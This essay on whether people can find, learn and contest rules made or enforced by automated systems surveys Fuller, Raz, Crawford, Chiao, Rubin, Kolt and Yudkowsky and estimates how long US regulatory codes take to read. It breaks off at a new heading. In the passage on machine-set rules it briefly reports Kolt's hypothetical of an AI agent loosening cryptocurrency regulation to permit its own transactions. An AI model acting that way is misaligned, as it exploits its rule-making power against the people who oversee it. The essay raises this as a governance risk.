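# Legible and learnable rules in automated governance

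## What legible rules are, and how machines come to make and enforce them

An automated governance system is software, including artificial intelligence (AI), that writes, applies or enforces rules binding on people. Examples include a camera network that fines speeding drivers and a program that calculates a family's housing benefit. A system's ruleset is all the rules it imposes on people. Many legal philosophers hold that people should be able to find out what such rules require of them. A clerk has to more or less understand a rule to apply it, but a computer can apply a rule just as well even if none of the people subject to it have ever read it.

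The rule of law is the ideal that those in power should act through public, stable and general rules that bind them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) includes public knowledge of the law in this ideal, meaning that people can study the law, work out what it requires and plan around it. According to the entry, laws set requirements for citizens and also instruct officials what to do when citizens fail to comply. A secret law is no use to citizens but may still work well as an instruction to officials. Rules in software start out like secret laws, because the code instructs the machine whether or not anyone writes a version for the people it affects.

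### Four qualities and a parking rule

Legibility means that the people bound by rules can find and understand them. Learnability means that a person can come to know and use the ruleset as a whole in a reasonable time. Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what the system will decide. Contestability is people's practical ability to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and get it changed.

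A ruleset can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a city hands its parking enforcement to software. Each of its 3,000 streets has its own permitted hours, stated on a plain sign. The rules are legible because any driver who stops can read what applies there. But nobody could learn them all, so a driver planning a day of deliveries would have to look up every street. Now suppose the city replaces the signs with the single instruction "Park considerately", and a model trained on past complaints decides who gets a fine. The instruction is easy to memorise, but no driver could predict what fines they would get.

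A rule can also be predictable without being legible. If the city kept its rule secret but the software fined every car after exactly two hours, drivers would soon learn the limit and plan around it, at least until the city changed it. The city could instead post a two-hour limit everywhere, enforce it without fail, and take each fine directly from the driver's bank account, with no office to complain to. That system would be legible, learnable and predictable, but a driver fined because the camera misread a number plate would have no way to contest it.

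Contestability alone does little for people who never learn that a rule exists. In *The problem of complex legislation*, the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford (2024) describes a person who could claim a social security benefit but does not apply because they have never heard of it. A right of appeal does not help them, because there is no decision to appeal.

Crawford also proposes a threshold for how much knowledge of the law people may fairly expect to have. Legislation is "reasonably knowable" if a hypothetical average person can find it, navigate it and form a reasonable understanding of its legal effect, using a reasonable amount of time and other resources. People need not know every statute in force or predict its effect with certainty. Crawford deliberately leaves open how much time counts as reasonable. That may not matter much for a philosophical argument, but anyone testing whether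 people can learn a ruleset will have to set a specific amount of time.

### Scott's legibility runs the other way

The word "legibility" is well known in political science from James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which used it to describe how well officials can read a population. Permanent surnames, land registers, standard weights and measures and regular street plans all helped a distant tax collector to know who lived in a village and what they owned, without needing the villagers' local knowledge. Legibility of rules concerns the reverse, how well people can read the state.

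Automated governance usually needs plenty of legibility in Scott's sense. A benefits program cannot calculate anything until someone has reduced a household to an income, a rent and a number of children. But people can become more legible to the state without its rules becoming more legible to them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) suggests that AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals on their own) could search government payments for fraud and camera footage for traffic offences. Such agents would make claimants and drivers far easier for the state to read, but those people would know no more than before about what triggers an investigation.

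### King Rex and Fuller's eight requirements

The best-known list of what rules need in order to work as law comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, a book of 1964 that he revised in 1969. Fuller tells of a king named Rex who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight different ways. Each failure yields a requirement, here under the one-word names that the philosopher David Luban later gave them:

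1. Generality: Rex decides each dispute as it arrives, and no rule emerges that covers the next one.
2. Publicity: he writes a code and keeps it secret.
3. Prospectivity: he judges with hindsight, so that his subjects learn the rule after they have acted.
4. Clarity: he publishes a code that nobody can understand.
5. Consistency: the wording improves, and the provisions turn out to contradict one another.
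6. Feasibility: the contradictions go, but the new code demands the impossible, such as reaching the throne within ten seconds of a summons.
7. Constancy: he amends the code so often that nobody can keep up.
8. Congruence: the text finally settles, and Rex's own judgments bear no relation to it.

A single order can fall short of being a law in several ways. In *The Gold Standard*, Tucsa (2020) imagines a secret "law" that made it an offence for one named farmer to produce more than a set amount of milk during two months that had already passed. The order is not general, public or prospective, and the farmer could have obeyed it only by luck.

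Joseph Raz disagreed with Fuller about a good deal, but he derived similar requirements from the idea that law exists to guide conduct. People cannot follow guidance that they have no way of knowing, understanding or relying on. *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (2025) quotes his statement that "the law to be law must be capable of guiding behaviour, however inefficiently". Raz concluded that rules should be prospective, relatively stable, open, general and clear. His requirements for institutions included independent judges, accessible courts, and limits on the discretion of enforcement agencies.

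Fuller thought his eight requirements also had moral weight. To judge people by unpublished or retroactive rules, he wrote, is to show indifference to their powers of self-determination. H. L. A. Hart, the leading opponent of that view, replied that rules for effective poisoning could meet all eight requirements, yet nobody would credit poisoners with an inner morality (exchange recounted in Harmon 2025, *Declaring Law*). Raz similarly objected that a knife must be able to cut to be a knife, whatever its owner does with it. As Tucsa points out, this dispute concerns only half of Fuller's argument. Hart and Raz both accepted the other half, that rules which ignore the requirements cannot guide anyone, and this is already much of what we need to judge an automated system.

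In *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, Luban (2000) reads Fuller as describing the professional ethics of people who design and apply rules, comparable to the ethics of lawyers. If Luban is right, an engineer who turns a benefits statute into code takes on some of a lawmaker's duties.

*Fuller on Law and Morality* (Pomona College, 2024) discusses a passage in which Fuller wrote that total failure in any one of the eight respects leaves something "not properly called a legal system at all". He treated lesser failures as a matter of degree, so a legal system can "half exist". Raz later revised his account in *The Law's Own Virtue* (2018), which makes the avoidance of arbitrary government central and holds that government action must show an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed. A ruleset that everyone knows could still fail that requirement.

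### Applying, drafting and setting rules

Automated governance systems differ in how much of the lawmaking they do. The most familiar ones apply rules that people wrote. In an average-speed camera scheme, legislators or road authorities set the limit. Software reads number plates at two points, divides the distance by the time between them, and flags every car whose average speed was over the limit. People can look up the limit and check the arithmetic. The weak point is the translation from law to code. Programmers have to settle questions that the legislators left open, and they can get the law wrong, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments.

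Other systems draft rules for people to approve. Kolt's clearest case is the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, which in 2023 passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to use AI for national legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with it. Some American federal judges already use AI to research case law and formulate opinions. In all of these cases a person or an elected body makes the final decision, so the rule legally has a human author. How much that protects anyone depends on how closely the approver reads. A council can debate a single AI-written bill line by line, but an official who has to sign off on hundreds of AI-written provisions in a week is in practice letting the machine set the rules.

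Systems that set rules without a human approving each one have so far appeared mainly in marginal settings. Kolt finds rules that adapt in real time in online communities of AI agents, where machines govern other machines. Kolt also cites the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to shape the behaviour of its model Claude. Several Claude models contributed to it and often supplied first-draft text. But that document governs an AI model, and the company's staff invited the help.

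Partial examples of machine-made rules that bind people are easier to find. When an agency trains a model on past cases to pick out suspicious claims, the model applies a criterion that no legislator wrote and that the agency's own staff may be unable to state. The statute still defines fraud, but the model determines who has to prove their innocence. Kolt expects this kind of discretion to grow, with AI agents deciding which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. An agent that can influence the rules governing its own conduct could also write or enforce them leniently. Kolt gives the example of an agent that loosens cryptocurrency regulation to allow its own transactions. This would violate the rule-of-law principle that rulers are also bound by law.

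### Kolt's four threats, set against Fuller's list

Kolt's article is about superintelligence, by which he means AI agents that generally outperform humans at cognitive tasks and economically valuable work. It describes four ways law made by such agents could damage the rule of law, and its footnotes cite particular pages of Fuller for each. These are forecasts, based far more on argument than on cases.

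Speed threatens the constancy of law. If agents reason and write faster than any legislature, they could produce new rules too quickly for people to know what the law is at a given time. Even if each amendment improved on the last, people would be as unable to keep up as Rex's subjects were when he kept revising his code.

Rules are less clear if agents reason in ways that people cannot follow. Kolt's example is a judicial opinion by an AI that reasons in a language only other AIs can decipher, so that people struggle to extract any standard from it. This matters in common-law systems because the reasons in a judgment are part of the law that later courts apply. The danger is smaller when people can understand a rule without knowing the reasons for it. If an AI banned left turns at a junction based on calculations that no engineer could reconstruct, drivers would still understand the sign.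 They would have trouble only if they wanted to argue that the ban was a mistake.

A machine lawmaker might also misjudge what people can do, and so violate Fuller's requirement that laws be feasible. Kolt imagines a legal standard of care that obliges people to monitor and guard against an unfathomable number of risks. An AI system might meet this standard easily, but for a person it would resemble Rex's ten-second summons. The only people able to comply might be those who could pay for an AI to do it for them.

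The remaining threat Kolt identifies is to both generality and publicity. He argues that rules that adapt in real time would have neither, and would therefore cease to be law and become an exercise of arbitrary power. This goes too far as a claim about all adaptive rules, since a road toll that changes every few minutes may come from one published formula that treats all drivers alike. Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepted particular orders as long as "open and relatively stable general rules" guide how they are made. Kolt's conclusion is much stronger where the formula is secret or keeps changing, or where the machine gives each person a separate command for each situation, which some legal scholars call a micro-directive. Fuller used the term "managerial direction" for rule by detailed instruction in pursuit of a superior's goals. He thought it was different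 from law but not always wrong, since not every task of government suits general rules.

AI could also help meet one of Fuller's eight requirements, that laws not contradict each other. Kolt acknowledges in a footnote, citing Fuller on contradictions, that AI agents might produce more consistent laws, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law. This hope is reasonable because software can compare a draft with the whole statute book, which few human drafters have time to do. But Kolt also expects most legal agents to run on a handful of models, so the agent drafting a statute and the agent judging cases under it may share the same biases and agree even when both are wrong.

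That leaves prospectivity and congruence, which none of the four threats directly involves. Very fast change could endanger prospectivity if a rule changed between a person's act and the decision on it, and the system applied the newer version. AI agents could improve congruence by applying published rules exactly, but this could also make the system harder to contest. Human agencies catch only some offences, whereas AI agents could bring about what Kolt calls "perfect enforcement", penalising even the smallest breach. Kolt regards this as a danger because it would leave no room for civil disobedience, and people trying to challenge a rule could face sanctions before they reached a court.

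None of Fuller's requirements limits how many rules there may be. A government could publish ten million rules, all of them general, clear, stable, consistent and individually easy to obey. A person who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need 57 years to read them all once. Kolt touches on this problem by quoting *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues fear that law could become incomprehensible to humans, who would then lose the ability to take part in the legal system as autonomous agents. Requiring rules to be learnable would rule out such a code. But learnability is much harder to insist on than Fuller's requirements, because much modern law is already too technical for lay people, who rely on professionals to tell them what it requires.

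## Deciding whether people need to know the rules: the arguments for and against

The idea that people should be able to learn all of a machine's rules goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which discusses what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree. Programmers would write only a starting procedure, the "initial dynamic", which would determine what people wanted the AI to be and could then rewrite or replace itself.

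In section 3.3 of the paper, Yudkowsky makes three suggestions about what life under such an AI might be like. The AI should choose a small set of universal background rules instead of optimising every detail of individual lives. The rules should work "scrutably", so that people can understand, predict and manipulate their world. The ruleset should also be small enough for people to learn and understand all of it in a reasonable time. He comments that this would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

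He used "rules" to mean "apparent behaviors of Nature, not legal regulations". One background rule now is that people age, weaken and die, and he would like the opposite. Nobody can break a rule like this, so it needs no police, fines or courts. People also learn many laws of nature without reading anything, as a toddler learns about gravity by dropping things. Learning a regulation by experience is much worse, because the lesson is a punishment. The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham compared it to a man making laws for his dog by waiting until the dog does something wrong and then beating it.

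Automated governance can enforce a limit that people are able to break, as a speed camera does, or make breaking it impossible, as a payments system does when it blocks transfers above a set amount. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword argues that a law nobody can disobey is really discipline, management or administration. *Conclusions*, from the computational law research project COHUBICOL, extends this to norms that nobody can contest in court. Yudkowsky's proposal applies directly to the payments limit. Applying it to regulations needs more support, because people can disobey a regulation, ask a lawyer about it or appeal.

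Yudkowsky gave seven reasons why programmers should not build his three suggestions into the AI at the start. The suggestions would make the AI harder to build. They were guesses and might be wrong. They were only means to an end, and they mattered only if people wanted to live under such an AI. A decent initial dynamic would have to be able to work them out itself. They would be harder to take out later than to put in. They were also too much fun to speculate about.

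Most of these reasons assume an AI that can find out what people want and then rebuild itself accordingly. A benefits program will not do that, so if a housing ministry leaves learnability out of the specification, the program will not add it later. The worry about getting stuck with a bad choice is also different in an ordinary government, because a legislature can quickly lift a limit on the length of the tax code but would need years to simplify a code that had grown without one.

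Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky imagines an AI predicting that people's far wiser future selves would prize cheesecake for a reason people today cannot understand. He thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but probably not encouraging everyone to eat them. By section 3.3 he treats this distinction, too, as something to leave out of the initial dynamic if it gets in the way. The distinction is still useful to a designer, because people usually have many options left under an unexplained prohibition and only one under an unexplained command.

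### From precedent to gravity

The 2004 suggestions came with almost no argument. Yudkowsky supplied one in *Free to Optimize* (2009), an essay that begins with the legal doctrine of precedent. Courts in many countries follow earlier courts' decisions even though later judges may know more. This had seemed absurd to him, since an engineer who knows better does not have to copy an old design. He changed his mind when he learned the usual rationale, which is that people sign contracts and make other choices based on how they expect courts to rule, so a court that keeps improving on past decisions makes it harder for them to plan. On this view, the purpose of law is to give people a predictable setting in which to improve their own lives.

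There are arguments for precedent besides predictability. One reader commented under the essay that judges who know their decisions will bind later judges have an incentive to develop good rules instead of favouring whichever party they feel sorry for. Another complained that a consistent system endlessly repeats its mistakes. Precedent can also make the law harder to learn. Every binding decision adds to the law, so the system may become more predictable to lawyers who have read the cases and less predictable to everyone else.

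The economist F. A. Hayek argued long before Yudkowsky that predictable law helps people plan. Kogelmann (2026), in *Planning, Market Dynamism, and the Rule of Law*, points out that Hayek also favoured free markets, which upset plans too. A baker can lose her shop because of a new licensing rule or because a supermarket opens across the road. Development economists usually reply that legal disruption does more economic harm than market disruption. Kogelmann does not think this solves the problem. He would replace the appeal to planning with John Stuart Mill's idea that a good life consists in exercising creativity. The objection applies less to Yudkowsky than to Hayek, because Yudkowsky cares mainly about whether people can see how their actions affect what happens to them. The baker's plans may fail when the supermarket opens, but she can see why her customers left and try lower prices or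 different bread.

Yudkowsky then describes living by one's own strength as steering one's future while understanding something of how one's actions lead to their consequences. A helper also steers that future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave plenty undone, but a superintelligent one might leave nothing, so that the good outcome would arrive whatever the person chose. People might also rely on the help so much that they stopped trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. An AI could try to prevent this by hiding how reliable its help was, but Yudkowsky rejects that solution because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

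The evidence for this step is thin. Yudkowsky treats the overhelped child as a common observation and gives no figures. He also mentions a finding that organisms would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, but admits it may be bogus.

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI ensures that you end up with at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives you $250. Although you earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, your work made no difference to the total, because if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million. A second AI gives you $1,000,000 regardless of what you earn, so you earn your $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI gave you 4,000 times as much, but on the view Yudkowsky favours it constrained you less, because every dollar you earned added to your total.

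| You earn | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Governments face the same choice. A benefit that falls by a dollar for every dollar earned works like the top-up, and an unconditional basic income works like the outright gift. The top-up rule is so simple that everybody could learn it, predict their payment exactly and see that extra work would gain them nothing. So the money example explains why outcomes should depend on what people do, but not why people need to know the rules. For that, Yudkowsky needs the other half of his description of strength, that people understand the connection between their actions and the outcomes, because a tax credit that rewards work does not help people steer their lives if they have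 never heard of it.

Yudkowsky himself raises another difficulty. The AI in the first case hands over $250 and leaves, and if you then stopped working, you would have only $250. So the complaint seems to be about how the AI reached its decision. But nobody would object if an AI did the same thing because it had only $250 to give, which makes it unclear why the decision process should matter. Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care how a result comes about. Many want to have made their own living, for example, although it does not matter who cures cancer. He adds that an AI with a different way of deciding would probably not have arrived at exactly $250.

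A reader's comment under *Free to Optimize* suggests a better answer, which is to look at what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. The complaint is then about the AI's policy, whatever goes on inside the AI. An inspector could check the policy from outside by feeding in different earnings and comparing the payments. A single case would not be enough to tell two policies apart. Suppose one AI pays you $1,000,000 whatever you earn, and another pays whatever brings your total to exactly $1,999,750. If you earned $999,750, both would pay you $1,000,000.

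Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI could help people by giving them a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough to build on, and otherwise not meddling. He compares such rules to gravity. People would pray to anything that resembled a god, he writes, but they do not pray to gravity to ignore their aeroplanes, because they understand how it works and know that it does not adapt to individuals. They use that knowledge to fly. He thinks any other form of help should be at least as good as this. He says modern legal systems fail badly by this measure because nobody can know all the regulations. A comment under the essay suggests that one person should be able to read the whole law in a month.

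One reader doubted that better rules could be simple. "Nobody dies by accident" is a short rule, but somebody has to decide what counts as an accident, and people could end up living under the judgement of an alien mind. Someone replied in the comments that people need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them. That works for a ban on left turns, but less well for rules that take judgement to apply, because people have to predict the AI's judgement each time.

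Simplicity also has to be judged by what people find simple. Another comment observes that a judge's thinking is far more complicated than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, yet people find the judge easier to predict because the judge thinks in ways similar to their own. People might not have this advantage when predicting an AI.

An AI that could foresee how everyone would respond to each possible ruleset could also steer individuals' lives through its choice of rules. A small ruleset would make this harder, because even a perfect forecaster could do little to arrange one person's life through ten universal rules without disturbing everyone else's. A ruleset of ten billion could include a rule for each person. This may be as good a reason to keep rulesets small as making them learnable, though Yudkowsky does not give it.

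However, rules modelled on gravity would leave no room for forgiveness or appeal, whereas a court can hear from someone who missed a deadline because they were in hospital.

### Chiao: a right to challenge instead of advance knowledge

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao puts this opportunity to object at the centre of the rule of law. His *Hyperlexis and the Rule of Law* (2021) starts from the vast number of rules in modern states, known as hyperlexis, which prevents people from reliably using the law as a guide. If the rule of law is valuable because it enables planning, these states would seem to have lost much of it. Chiao instead proposes a "contestatory" conception, in which the rule of law requires an adequate opportunity to challenge officials' decisions because, on this view, officials should give citizens reasons and not merely exercise power over them.

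This view should appeal to anyone who supports a large welfare state. A disability benefit that covers many different conditions needs many rules, and it would be strange to call the benefit lawless because no claimant has memorised them.

Crawford replies that complexity gets in the way of challenges too. People find it harder to see that they have a case, and lawyers need more time to argue it, which makes a challenge more expensive. Courts can review only a tiny share of government decisions, and many decisions are too small to fight over. Hardly anyone will go to court over a permit to cut down a tree in their garden, but people would like to know beforehand whether they may do it. Some scholars argue that judicial review also improves decisions that never reach a court, because officials know that someone might challenge them. Crawford finds the evidence mixed. Some studies report better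 decisions, while others find no wider effect or conclude that officials merely learn to make their decisions "review proof".

Crawford's deeper objection is that even if challenges were easy, people who can learn what the law requires only by going to court must act before they find out. She compares this to Bentham's dog law. The verdict may guide them afterwards, but only if they are thinking of doing the same thing again.

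Crawford seems right about choices that people make before any official is involved, but her point about the burden of challenging decisions is weaker against a well-designed automated system. To contest a decision, a person needs to know only which rule the system applied and which facts it used, and software that applies written rules can print both on the decision letter. Chiao's conception therefore requires only that each applied rule be legible, and a ruleset that nobody could learn might satisfy it. Other accounts of the rule of law require more. *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, sets out five principles for government agencies, which include notice as well as justification and procedural fairness.

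Chiao's later paper on decisions by machines, *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (2023), examines a common intuition that showing something is true of many people just like you is very different from showing that it is true of you. Algorithms appear to show only what is true of people like you. Chiao argues that a judge who keeps a defendant in custody because of drug use and unstable employment does the same, generalising from other people, perhaps on weaker evidence than an algorithm would have. He concludes that the rule of law may be a loose set of values that some algorithmic judging could serve.

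Contesting such a judgment could still be difficult. A defendant who hears that the judge is worried about unstable employment can mention a job that starts on Monday. If a model has weighed hundreds of variables, the defendant may not know which fact to dispute. Chiao thinks better data, engineering and regulation can largely deal with opacity. His conception of the rule of law depends on their doing so, since people cannot answer reasons they aren't given.

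He went further in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture announced by the University of Oxford. According to its abstract, governing by rules is valuable because people have limited memories, are prone to favouritism and find it hard to coordinate on a large scale. Advanced AI does not share these limitations, so it might help people overcome them without general rules, and the rule of law might then become less valuable.

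This argument is strongest when applied to those who govern. Rules restrain judges who play favourites, and an impartial machine might not need that restraint. But the people it governs would still be forgetful. They would still have to decide whether to take a job or build a shed without knowing how the machine would respond, unless they asked an AI adviser each time. A machine that decided every case from scratch, however fairly, would also be much like the god that Yudkowsky expects people to pray to.

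### Rubin: statutes as instructions to officials

The American law professor Edward Rubin raised a different doubt in *Law and Legislation in the Administrative State* (1989). He questioned whether most statutes are addressed to the public at all. He distinguished "transitive" statutes, which settle a policy question directly, from "intransitive" ones, which require an agency to settle it.

Peter Strauss, in *Legislative Theory and the Rule of Law* (1989), a reply to Rubin, illustrates the difference with two safety laws. In the late nineteenth century, accidents killed over 2,000 American railway workers a year and injured over 20,000. An Act of 1893 told the railways exactly what to install, including power brakes, automatic couplers and grab bars. By 1966, car accidents were killing over 50,000 Americans a year. An Act of that year told an agency to set safety standards that were "reasonable,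 practicable and appropriate". A railway manager could read the 1893 Act and know what to buy, but a car maker who read the 1966 Act would learn almost nothing about how to build a car.

According to Crawford, Rubin saw statutes as internal government instructions. On this view, even a statute that creates a crime is an instruction to officials to charge, try and punish those who commit it. Such instructions can be as technical as the job requires. If the legislature wants the public to understand them, it can have the agency explain them through announcements, advice and educational programmes. On this theory, the public would not need to be able to read an automated system's code, as long as someone told them how it affected them.

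Crawford thinks Rubin underestimates how many statutes still give orders to the public. Legislatures keep creating offences outside the traditional criminal law, in statutes on food, alcohol, planning, pollution and hairdressing. Australia's Customs Act forbids anyone to move certain goods without a permit. The aim is probably to control the movement of these goods, not to ban it, but an exporter who doesn't know about the permit still faces a penalty.

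She also argues that people need to know the law for much more than avoiding punishment. Someone who fails to make a valid will, set up a company or claim a benefit does not get what they wanted, even though nobody fines them. Some of these goals exist only because of law. If all property passed automatically to the eldest child, nobody could sensibly aim to make a will. Crawford draws on the legal theorist Lisa Austin, who points out that rules of this kind are instructions, and that people have to know instructions to follow them. A slow driver can obey a speed limit without knowing it is there, but people rarely make a valid will by accident. Even a law that requires nothing of anyone can affect their plans. Recent UK legislation presumes that adults consent to donate their organs when they die unless they opt out, so anyone who objects needs to know about it.

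This is Crawford's most effective reply to Rubin. It matters a great deal for automated systems that handle benefits, permits or visas, because a person can lose a large sum under a rule that never required them to do anything.

Crawford concedes that the public may not need to know some statutes, such as those on a department's internal budget. But she doubts that officials can cope with complexity as well as people tend to assume. In some countries many officials are junior or on temporary contracts, and the law keeps changing. When officials cannot follow a statute, the legislature has a reason to simplify it, but that reason largely disappears once a computer applies the statute.

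Strauss accepted Rubin's description of how statutes had changed, but thought it raised the question of who controls the officials. If a statute leaves the real decisions to an agency, people need another way to control what the agency does. Members of Congress had little time to do this for them. Strauss quotes a finding that members spent almost a full day a week on legislative research and reading in 1965, but only about eleven minutes a day on reading by 1977. Congress had come to rely on thousands of staff, who also needed supervising. A legislature that let an AI fill in the details of its statutes would have the same problem, and it would be worse if neither members nor staff could understand what the AI had written.

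### Vague laws and official guidance

Some scholars think lawyers overrate certainty. Jeremy Waldron defends a statute that tells motorists to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed, because drivers can use their own intelligence to work out what it requires. Mireille Hildebrandt and Laurence Diver, responding to proposals to turn legislation into code, value the openness of legal language because it allows someone to reflect before applying a rule to a case it fits badly.

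Crawford replies that these arguments concern how much of the law people need to know and how they can learn it, and do not show that people can manage without knowing it. Waldron's drivers expect some rule about speed and have a fair idea of what other people consider reasonable. Vague laws work less well when they go beyond shared moral norms. People know without reading a statute that murder is a crime, but an exporter would learn very little from a law against moving "inappropriate goods".

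The defence of complex law she takes most seriously is that people can learn what they need from sources other than the statute. For example, someone can obey a law they have never read if a lawyer has told them about it. Few people will hire a lawyer to find out whether they can return a broken television, but governments now answer many such questions for free, with leaflets, calculators and chatbots.

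Her main worry is what happens when this guidance is wrong. To put a statute into plain words or code, an agency has to interpret it, which may change its meaning. Courts in many common-law countries give the agency's interpretation little or no weight, so a person who followed the official website might lose their case and have little redress. Courts could instead defer to the agency. American courts did something like this under the *Chevron* doctrine until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. But deference lets an agency largely decide the limits of its own powers.

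One partial solution would be to make guidance binding only in the person's favour, so that nobody is penalised for following advice from an official tool. This is fairly easy with fines but harder with benefits, because the agency could have to pay out money that the legislature never authorised.

If the same automated system advises people and decides their cases, its advice will nearly always match its decisions, even when both depart from the statute. People could then plan with confidence and never discover that the law entitled them to more.

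Guidance is a particularly poor substitute for the rules themselves when people are judging their government, because voters will not learn much from a ministry's own leaflet about what is wrong with its rules. Crawford notes that complex legislation may leave voters unable to scrutinise the work of the legislators they elect. Rizzi Brignoli, in *Democracy and the Rule of Law*, also argues that citizens must be able to understand the law, and that formal validity is not enough.

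### Who needs to know which rules, and for what

A designer does not have to choose one of these positions for a whole system, because people use the same rules for different purposes. Take a program that decides claims for housing benefit:

| Person | What they need to know | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who might qualify | That the benefit exists, roughly who can get it and how to apply | To claim it |
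| Someone who receives it | Which changes to report, and how extra earnings would affect the payment | To avoid penalties and decide how much to work |
| Someone whose claim failed | Which rule the program applied and what facts it used | To challenge the decision |
| A caseworker or judge | The detailed rules, and how the code interprets the statute | To correct mistakes |
| A voter or legislator | The main policy choices, and who gains or loses from them | To decide whether to change the rules |

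Chiao's conception is most useful to someone whose claim has failed. Someone who might qualify needs much less detail, but needs it before applying. Rubin's leaflets might supply it, if they reach the right people. A recipient thinking about a second job needs to know how fast the benefit falls as earnings rise. That rate is one of the few numbers in the system that many people would use, so it should be simple even if other parts of the calculation are not.

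The designer also has to decide what people should know by heart. Drivers need to know who has priority at a junction because they cannot stop each time to look it up. A claimant can look up the income limit for a benefit if they know the benefit exists. The demand that people be able to learn the rules is therefore most convincing for everyday actions that leave no time to check, and for a short list of what else there is to look up. For other rules, it may be enough that people can find and understand them when they need to. That would change if a single system governed most of what people do, because they could not keep stopping to look up rules that applied to nearly every decision. This is closer to the situation Yudkowsky had in mind.

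Some rules may need to stay hidden from the people they affect. If a tax office announced that it never checks deductions below $500, many people would claim $499. Crawford cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen in connection with the view that a legislature may have legitimate reasons for letting a criminal law differ from what the public believes it says. But the philosopher Renée Jorgensen argues that when an agency predicts which individuals are likely to break the law, people must be able to anticipate which variables it will use as predictors and act to avoid them. She also objects to treating characteristics that people did not choose as evidence of law-breaking.

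By this test, a benefits agency could treat repeated late reporting as a sign of possible fraud if claimants knew about it, because they could then report on time. It could not use a claimant's place of birth, even if it did so openly. A harder case is a variable that fraudsters can change more easily than honest people can, such as having a prepaid phone. If the agency disclosed that it used this variable, fraudsters would switch to phone contracts, while poorer claimants who could not get a contract would remain under suspicion. On Jorgensen's view, the agency should then stop using the variable rather than keep it secret.

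## Limiting how many rules there are and how often they change

Crawford did not say how much time people can reasonably be expected to spend learning the law, but Yudkowsky did in a comment under *Free to Optimize*. He proposed a constitutional rule that one person must be able to read all of the law in one month, while sleeping eight hours a night and taking regular bathroom breaks.

A reading speed converts this limit into a word count. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 an hour, or 7.2 million in 30 days of reading 16 hours a day. That schedule leaves no time for meals, and an eight-hour day gives a more realistic 3.6 million. Even this is generous, because reading a rule once is not the same as learning it, and because most people have jobs. Someone who read for an hour every evening would need 16 months to get through 7.2 million words.

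Another reader suspected legislators of deliberately making laws incomprehensible to hide favours for campaign donors. The reader pointed to the US tax code and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation but gave no evidence about anyone's motives. Legal codes could also grow without any such intent. The people who want a new rule press hard for it, while everyone else loses only a few minutes reading it and has little reason to object. If the total number of rules were fixed, supporters of a new rule would have to find an old one to remove.

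### How long real codes take to read

The US Code of Federal Regulations contains the rules of federal agencies but not acts of Congress or court decisions, so it is only part of what Yudkowsky meant by the law. It grew from 35.4 million words in 1970 to 104.6 million in 2016, according to the Mercatus Center's *The Impossibility of Comprehending, or Even Reading, All Federal Regulations*. The centre, which argues for less regulation, assumed that someone reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, or 30 million words a year.

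At 250 words a minute, reading the 2016 code takes about three and a half years, as the centre calculated. But its figure for the 1970 code, slightly less than a year, is wrong. It should be 1.18 years, which makes the increase 2.3 years, not the almost two years the centre reported. The centre's 1970 figure and its reported increase are correct only for someone reading 300 words a minute. At either speed, the reading time almost tripled between 1970 and 2016 because the code almost tripled in length.

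More recently, the economist Patrick McLaughlin found in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (2026) that the code had shrunk by 611,419 words, or 0.57 per cent, which implies a total of about 107 million. The Mercatus Center's *A Snapshot of California Regulation in 2019* counted 21.2 million words in California's regulations. In The Washington Post's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with 'Policy Sludge'* (2026), a team at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) put federal, state and municipal law together at more than 3 billion words.

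| Body of rules | Words | Years at 2,000 hours a year | Months at 16 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulations, 1970 | 35.4 million | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Federal regulations, 2016 | 104.6 million | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| Federal regulations, 2026 | about 107 million | 3.6 | 15 |
| California regulations, 2019 | 21.2 million | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| All US legal codes, 2026 | over 3 billion | over 100 | over 416 |

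Even the 1970 code was nearly five times as long as the more generous version of the limit allows. Reading the current federal code from start to finish would take about three and a half years of full-time work, and the recent cut would shorten that by about 41 hours, or one working week. It would take roughly 160 more cuts of the same size to bring the code down to 7.2 million words. Californians are also subject to their state's regulations.

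A useful limit has to count the rules that one person might need. The 3 billion figure measures how much a researcher would have to search, but no one has to obey the parking rules of every American town.

### What to count

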